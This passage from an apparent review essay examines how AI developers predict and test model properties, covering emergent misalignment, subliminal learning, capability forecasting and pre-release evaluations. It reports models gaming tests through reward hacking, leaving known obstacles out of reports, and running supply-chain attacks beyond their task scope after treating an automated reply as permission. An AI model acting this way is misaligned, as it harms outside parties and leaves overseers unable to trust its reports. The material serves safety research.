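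Researchers have reproduced the basic result in several model families and with different data, including incorrect medical advice and, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), risky financial advice. It appears both when fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters and when it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. An add-on of the smallest possible size (rank 1) was enough to produce it. Researchers who tried to teach a model the narrow fault without the broad one found no method that worked perfectly.

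*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that models broadly agreed on which training examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. This partially supports the idea that developers could use a small, cheap model to find dangerous examples and delete them before training a large one.

The experiments show that an outside company can accidentally change a model's general character by fine-tuning it on a faulty dataset after the original developer has finished testing. They are weak evidence that ordinary training often has this effect. Researchers chose the harmful data deliberately, and a developer careless enough to fine-tune a model on nothing but bad advice should be able to discover the mistake by inspecting the data. Much stronger models have also replaced GPT-4o, which was a leading commercial model when OpenAI released it in 2024.

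### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is a more natural route to the same result. In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes score well without doing the task. For instance, a programming model might alter the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. The developer has supplied no examples of bad behaviour, but the scoring rewards the model whenever it cheats successfully.

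In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this kind of cheating can generalise to wider misbehaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* lists their work with the experiments on insecure code and medical advice, as another case in which training on a narrow fault produced a generally misaligned model. The finding bears more directly on the release of new models than the others do, because flawed scoring is a familiar hazard of reinforcement learning. Developers knew that models exploit such flaws, but it was less obvious that a model rewarded for cheating at programming might also behave badly elsewhere.

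This gives developers a reason to treat cheating during training as more than a loss of quality. If they find that a model has been cheating on its tests, they can correct the scoring, but they should also check how the model behaves in conversations unrelated to those tests. A demonstration of the effect cannot establish how often flawed scoring causes it in practice, or how severe the flaw must be.

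### Subliminal learning

Developers often make smaller or cheaper models by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up traits of the teacher that are not mentioned in the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the design of the original subliminal learning work and repeat part of it. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything other than properly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest. They train a control student on numbers from a teacher without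 the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's animal more often than the control does. In the original work, misaligned behaviour could also pass to a student through numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

The reproduction used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The effect was clear in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. It also varied by trait. Donald Trump's name appeared in about 0.06% of a Qwen control student's answers about politicians, and in about 78% of answers from a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher. Yet Qwen students became *less* likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. The training also unintentionally weakened Qwen's usual reluctance to discuss politicians.

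Inspecting the data would have helped little. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers produced by a teacher with a preference from those produced by the control, and it did barely better than chance.

One proposed explanation for subliminal learning is that a model's representations of words and numbers overlap, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* supports this by showing that telling Qwen it loves a particular number made it more likely to favour the associated animal. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning in the original results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a developer may miss by checking only for the teacher's known quirks.

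Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the most serious challenge in June 2026, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that the effect in Qwen was strongest when the LoRA add-on had an intermediate size, and that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction about what the model is. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf after student models had trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a LoRA add-on of rank 8. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of answers mentioned a wolf.

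| System prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |
| None | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which seems right for these experiments. But the middle row offers little reassurance to someone testing a model, because the same student mentions a wolf in nearly every answer under one prompt and almost never under another. A tester who tried only the Qwen prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait had not passed on.

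Later work contradicts part of the challenge. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model while updating all its parameters. They also found it between models that differed in starting parameters, training text, size and architecture. Cloud and colleagues had failed to find such transfer. As recently as August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that teacher and student must start from the same parameters.

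Transfer was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. Those students typically exceeded their matched controls by 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the text both differed, only 19% of students favoured the animal more strongly than every control, typically by less than one percentage point. The strongest results across Pythia models often required training the students for so long that they became worse at predicting language.

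A different form of distillation worked more consistently. The student writes a text, and the researchers train it to match the probabilities that the teacher would have given to each next word. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. A few hundred distinct texts, each used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this method in post-training, so it is closer to ordinary practice than training on lists of random numbers. The transfer is also easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities can favour "bear" even where the text never mentions a bear. When the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison, much less of the preference passed on.

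Specialists have repeatedly misjudged when subliminal learning occurs, even after they knew it existed. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less of the hidden signal, but the effect grew stronger as they shortened the numbers from three digits to one. An outside expert probably could not have predicted any better than the developer which traits a given teacher would pass to a given student.

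It is unknown whether the effect survives in the strongest current models. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but others can no longer repeat those experiments because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service they used. Most later tests concern harmless preferences in small models. A developer who distils a new model from an older one therefore has good reason to test the new model too, under the system prompts it will be deployed with, even when the training data look clean and the older model has passed its own tests.

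## Predictions made before training, checked against results

A developer who can forecast what a model will be able to do has time to prepare safeguards or decide not to train the model. Forecasts are also a fairly direct test of the first premise of the case for caution, because if they were reliable, new models would have few unforeseen capabilities.

Researchers rarely record forecasts before a model exists. More often they run a backtest, in which they fit a method to weaker models and use it to predict the performance of stronger ones that already exist. Backtests are useful but easier to pass than forecasts, because researchers already know which abilities appeared and can choose tasks and formulas accordingly.

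### Extrapolating from smaller training runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of the model's performance. For the first, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It then fitted a scaling law to the smaller models' loss on internal code that had been kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

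The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI had its smaller models attempt each problem many times and recorded the pass rate $r$, the share of attempts that worked. It then averaged the logarithm of $r$ over a group of problems $P$ and fitted

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P[\log r(C)] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is computing power and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants.

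The logarithm makes progress visible while the success rate is still close to zero, as it did in the hindsight forecast of three-digit addition. When a pass rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, for example, its negative logarithm falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6.

OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval scores before training finished, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI shows in detail, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems.

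The method cannot use a problem that a small model never solves, because the model's success rate is zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore limited the fit to problems that every model involved could solve at least once, given enough attempts. As a result, the method can forecast how a weak ability will grow, but not when an absent one will appear. OpenAI's account of its forecasts also doesn't cover GPT-4's exam results, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%.

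OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A man who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 in return for a 10% chance of winning $5 is wrong to bet, even if he happens to win. But the prompt begins with examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes these examples as correctly labelled but misleading, since a model can match them by looking only at the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task. Anyone who had extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

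Forecasting loss is also less straightforward than GPT-4's forecast suggests. In 2020 an influential study concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data. In 2022 another found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had been training large models on too little text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of the unreliability of small-scale scaling laws to poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of each training step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They could not estimate a scaling law reliably when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

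Thorough tuning should therefore improve forecasts of loss, though it helps less with forecasts of capabilities. Lourie and colleagues accept evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, but they add that researchers often cannot predict what those capabilities will be.

### How often a single task follows a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. They found that scores lay close to a straight line, after a simple transformation of the models' loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped abruptly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

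The 39% applies to one set of tasks and models, and another set could give a very different share, so it isn't an estimate of how many abilities developers can forecast. It may also overstate how well the method predicts, because Lourie and colleagues tested whether a line fitted results that already existed, and a line that fits existing models can still miss the next one.

Trends also changed with details of the experiment. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, three showed clearly different patterns there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean scaling law in one study but rose and fell in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend did not appear in the study whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable, as they once did for neural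 network training.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces a problem with multiple-choice tests to the way they are scored. A model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a question. Testers keep only the listed options, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and count the most probable option as the model's answer. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

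The table shows how this can hide steady progress, using invented numbers for a question with two options.

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the wrong option | Right option's share after rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.08 | 43% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% | Correct |

The probability of the right option rises with each increase in model size, as a scaling law would suggest, but the medium model gets the question wrong because, only at that size, the wrong option is more probable than the right one.

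Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On a set of difficult school science questions, the unscaled log-probability of the right option correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, this was true for only about 40% of questions, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlation further. The Brier score, a smoother measure, did not restore it. This qualifies the advice from the earlier "mirage" paper, which Schaeffer also led, to look for smoother scores, because a smoother score can remove an artificial jump and still be hard to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters model the probabilities of the wrong options too.

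### Using other developers' models

A single developer rarely trains enough models to draw a detailed curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead combines results from 77 published models from 21 families. The families differ too much in efficiency for computing power to serve as a common scale, so the paper builds one from test scores.

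They first collected each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one such test usually do well on the others, and three summary numbers captured about 97% of the variation in the scores. The first, a general level of ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are a model's summary numbers, its predicted accuracy on a new task is

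$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha + \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3 .$$

The researchers choose $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s to fit the weaker models, then apply the formula to stronger ones. The formula allows for rapid improvement without a break in the trend. If $z$ rises in equal steps from $-4$ to $-2$, 0 and 2, accuracy goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%.

In a backtest, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and predicted the performance of 30 stronger ones. They report accurate forecasts on four tasks that others had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts based on computing power were much worse. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to exclude more of the stronger models from the fit because too many could already do the sums almost perfectly. That made the backtest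 harder, but a real forecaster couldn't choose the cutoff this way because they wouldn't know where performance will rise. Using a similar method and data from only weaker models, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

They then published their fitted formulas as forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the forecasts for the emergent tasks held up.

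This is one of the better results for forecasting, but someone has to train the new model and give it the standard tests before using the formula. The method resembles estimating a new chemical's hazards from its likeness to tested chemicals. To forecast before training, a developer must first predict the summary numbers from computing power. That is possible within a family of models, where general ability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of computing power, but the errors of the two forecasts combine. The method also needs some models that already score slightly above guessing on the task.

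### Fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

When every existing model scores no better than chance on a task, forecasters have almost nothing to extrapolate from. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got information from such models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, when it is still too weak to do the task from a prompt alone. With more examples, it starts to beat chance at an even higher loss.

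To make a forecast, Snell and colleagues saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model at many points in its training and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. They then estimated the loss $E$ at which models start to beat guessing after fine-tuning on $D$ examples, using the formula

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + c,$$

where $k$, $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning. They checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family.

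On all four tasks, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) of the loss at which the ability appeared. Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest copies from the fit to see how early they could have successfully forecast the ability. The table shows the ratio of the computing power of the earliest model that had the ability to that of the strongest model needed for the forecast.

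| Task | Greatest successful lead in computing power |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues concede that their lead of two to four times falls far short of OpenAI's 1,000 times. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since OpenAI was extrapolating an ability that its small models already had. Still, their lead is short if the next model uses ten times as much computing power. Their results on the school mathematics problems were also uneven, as one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

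Snell and colleagues made one forecast they could not check, because the model did not exist. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved almost none of a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues estimated that a version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Their standard for a successful forecast, which allowed an error of 0.1 nats, could become loose for larger models. By their calculation, only 0.15 nats separate the 70-billion-parameter model from the 325-billion-parameter one, so an error of 0.1 nats at that scale could mean a model more than twice the size.

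The method could still be useful for safety. If a small model can do a dangerous task after fine-tuning, a larger one may soon do it without fine-tuning, and anyone with the small model's weights and suitable examples may already be able to fine-tune it to do the task. To test for this, the developer has to collect examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them. Snell and colleagues suspect that the method will work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

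### Watching for a precursor during training

A developer might also be able to predict an ability from parts of the network that develop before it. The sudden improvement in using earlier text that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 depends on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head records at each position which word came just before. An induction head uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. According to Kendiukhov, the previous-token heads develop first, so their appearance might be an early sign of the ability.

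Howe (2026) tested such forecasts in a July preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. He trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. He raised an alarm when a network's previous-token score passed a threshold, and recorded when the network became clearly better at predicting repeated text.

The alarms went off in almost the same order as the abilities appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median alarm came 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared.

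Howe then stopped adjusting the rule and applied it once to new networks. For each network, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the ability would appear. The ability appeared within that window in all 10 networks with a different width and repetition rate, and in 9 of 10 networks trained on a different language.

He also tried to break his own method and found two ways to do it. First, he designed a language in which previous-token heads were useful for another purpose, then prevented the networks from learning to copy repeated text. The alarm went off in all ten networks, although none of them gained the ability. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of improvement in the network's predictions. Second, he found that halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. A rule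 based on proportions worked better. The ability typically appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the alarm, and a version of the rule that allowed a range around this figure succeeded for all five networks in a further blind test.

There is little reason yet to expect the same proportion to hold in a three-month training run, where it would give the developer about two weeks' warning. The evidence comes from one author's unreviewed preprint, with predictions registered in his own public repository, and covers one elementary ability in small models. Howe says he has not established that the method works for the most advanced models. Most of the worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and a developer with a single training run cannot measure the false-alarm rate. Howe found that the precursor also came first in public models from the Pythia and OLMo families, but those models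 were saved too infrequently, and with too few repeated runs, to test the timing.

### Human forecasters

People can forecast a model's abilities without a formula by combining trends with what they know about companies' plans and new techniques. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

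In one survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all outperformed human experts on the test by the winter of 2025–26.

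The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached this level. The experts may have erred partly by misjudging the models that already existed. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the comparison with o3 came from a baselining study that the researchers ran because of the experts' forecasts, so they did not have its results when they answered.

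A later forecast about programming was also too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test that adds new problems over time. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

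This is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 while the survey was open, so the forecast hardly predates the model. A reader commenting on the institute's article points out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. With so few problems, a model that solved five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The reader adds that the four leading models at the time of the question had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 was a smaller advance over those models as a group than over any one of them. Even so, the institute had found in earlier work that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

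Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI's effects too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI would complete all three, but only 5.2% did, a slightly smaller share than in the group without AI. The models already existed, so this was a forecast about people using them. The result suggests that it would be a mistake to raise every AI forecast to correct for underestimation, since the same kind of forecaster can underestimate test scores and overestimate practical consequences.

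### Why averages are easier to forecast

Averages have followed steadier trends than particular abilities. GPT-4's loss was an average over a large body of code, and its HumanEval forecasts were averages over groups of problems. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem can get worse as models grow. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the study behind the 46 tasks found that individual tasks could be hard to predict but that combining dozens gave clearer trends. The general level of ability that Ruan and colleagues extracted also rose steadily with computing power within each model family.

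As in the theory of quanta, an average can rise steadily even when every ability appears suddenly. If an index averages 46 tasks, and each task jumps from 0 to 100% at some point, each jump adds only 2.2 points. With a new jump every two months, the index would rise about 13 points a year in a nearly straight line. If one of those jumps were the ability to break into computer networks, the index would rise by the same 2.2 points as for any other task.

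A steady index is therefore poor evidence that new models will have no unexpected properties. It can still help a developer decide when to test more heavily, because it indicates roughly when models will reach a given level of general ability. Choosing which tests to run requires forecasts of particular abilities, which are much less reliable.

### Abilities nobody thought to measure

Each of these methods starts with something a person has chosen to look for. OpenAI needed a set of programming problems, Snell and colleagues needed examples for fine-tuning, and Howe needed an ability with a known precursor. Ruan and colleagues could predict performance on a new task from general test scores, but only after other models had attempted it. Human panels are more flexible, but they still answer questions someone has written for them.

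None of these forecasts would have revealed that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" makes GPT-3 malfunction, because nobody had a reason to test for it. They also predict models' abilities rather than their tendencies. A developer could have forecast a model's programming score perfectly and still not known that fine-tuning it on insecure code would make it hostile in unrelated conversations. Now that researchers have found that effect, developers can measure it in smaller models and try to forecast it in larger ones, but they can't do this for an effect that nobody has seen yet.

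## Tests on finished models before release

Once a model is trained, its developer can test it instead of predicting what it will do. The third premise of the case for caution is that these tests would find enough of the model's harmful properties before release. Whether they would depends on how testers choose what to look for, how many tests they can run, and whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

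### How an examination runs

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document they publish with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Testing starts with a list of hazards. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It compares its models with thresholds called High and Critical. Some tests count towards a threshold, and others are only informative.

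Testers also need access to the model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test about them, whatever it knows. SecureBio, an outside group specialising in biological risks, therefore examined several versions of the same model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had the full safeguards the public would get. Another lacked the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A third, which OpenAI never released, also lacked the model's own trained refusals.

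Capability tests then measure what the model can do. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model cannot have memorised unpublished results, though 21 is a small number. In another, the outside firm Sequitur Research had the model plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These organisms stand in for dangerous ones, so the result is useful only to the extent that the two are similar.

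Tests of disposition put the model in situations where it could misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users when its search tool is broken, or takes a planted opportunity to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most such tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from the newer card, along with the finding that the models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

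Outside testers can catch problems the developer has missed. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers rarely refused to help with a task about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused more often. SecureBio reported the problem, and before release OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably not have noticed the problem unless the classifiers failed.

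Finally, the developer decides what to do with the results. OpenAI concluded that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement. It still released both, because under its rules a high rating requires stronger safeguards but does not by itself forbid release.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests on GPT-6 Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Further investigation found that the model had discovered and combined previously unknown flaws to take control of well-defended software, and OpenAI rated it Critical. The company then required safeguards against malicious users and, separately, against unauthorised action by the model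 itself. OpenAI can also hold a model back because of poor results, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Government testers

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for capabilities that matter to national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. CAISI had also added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the earlier agreements date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them.

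Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the centre can test them in classified facilities. This gives it information that a private tester may lack, such as what a real attack on a sensitive system would require, but it also makes the work hard for outsiders to judge. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations revealed something new to the developer or changed a release.

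The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before release on security tasks in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

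Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

OpenAI's own comparison of Astra and Sol had the opposite result. The company simulated how each model would have handled tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. On this evidence, OpenAI called Astra the better aligned model.

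Both results can be correct. Attacking outsiders is seldom useful in ordinary coding work, and Astra misbehaved seriously in about 6 of every 10,000 simulated tasks. AISI drew on earlier incidents to build a situation in which such an attack was a way to reach the goal. One model can attack less often than another in ordinary work but more often under pressure, so OpenAI could not have determined from either test alone which model was safer. Even in the coding simulation, Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials.

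### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose that testers run $n$ independent tests and see no failure. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest rate that the testers cannot reject at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

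After 100,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be about 3 in 100,000. In a billion uses, that would mean 30,000 failures.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the testers can't tell. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, they would need to run about three billion tests without a failure, which is more than the number of uses they were trying to protect.

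How serious this is depends on the failure. Thirty thousand rude answers would embarrass a company, but the same number of attacks on outside computers would be a disaster.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers run 500 scenarios 200 times each, they have 100,000 results, but a fault that depends on the scenario has had only 500 chances to appear, so the bound on the share of bad scenarios is 3 in 500, or 0.6%. The formula further assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Testers usually pick difficult prompts on purpose, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic. The average rate is also the wrong measure of the threat from attackers, who pick difficult prompts on purpose and may try thousands until one works.

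### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Testers can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that gives a forbidden answer to a prompt 1% of the time will usually pass a single test on that prompt, and so will a model that gives it one time in a billion. If testers can measure these probabilities directly, they can tell the two models apart without seeing a failure.

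Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more prompts. If $p$ is the probability of the bad behaviour on a given prompt, define the prompt's score as

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share should fall in roughly a straight line:

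$$\log S(\psi) \approx a - b\,\psi .$$

Testers fit $a$ and $b$ to the riskiest prompts they have tried, then extend the line to prompts they have not tried.

The invented numbers below follow such a line. With 1,000 prompts, testers could measure the values in the first three rows and would have to extrapolate the last two.

| Group of prompts | Probability of the bad behaviour is at least |
|---|---|
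| Riskiest 10% | 0.00001% |
| Riskiest 1% | 0.03% |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | 14% |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | 37% |

If the testers took one answer to each of their 1,000 prompts, they would have about a 91% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, they could conclude from the 3/n bound only that the failure rate was below 0.3%. If the line holds, the model will fail about 90 times in a million uses, and the testers could have forecast this from the same 1,000 prompts.

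Jones and colleagues tried the method on harmful information about 19 substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They forecast how often the model would meet prompts whose probability of producing the harmful output exceeded a set level, from 10% to 90%. The forecasts were effective even when no such prompt had appeared in the sample. The choice of formula matters a great deal. A rival formula, the log-normal, moderately underestimated the risk from the most dangerous prompts, so its forecasts of how often they would appear were far too low.

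A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used the same branch of statistics. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose risk is at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a risk above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The researchers took 309 requests in 25 wordings each, estimated $F$ from 30% of them, and obtained reliable forecasts for the other 70%.

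Both methods work only if users' prompts resemble those testers tried. In the 2026 test, the new prompts came from the same collection as the original ones, which is the most favourable case. Testers also have to specify the behaviour they are looking for in advance. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of telltale keywords, because the probability of any one complete answer is tiny. That works for a known chemical, but it is hard to see what keyword would reveal a form of deception that nobody has described.

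### Replaying real conversations

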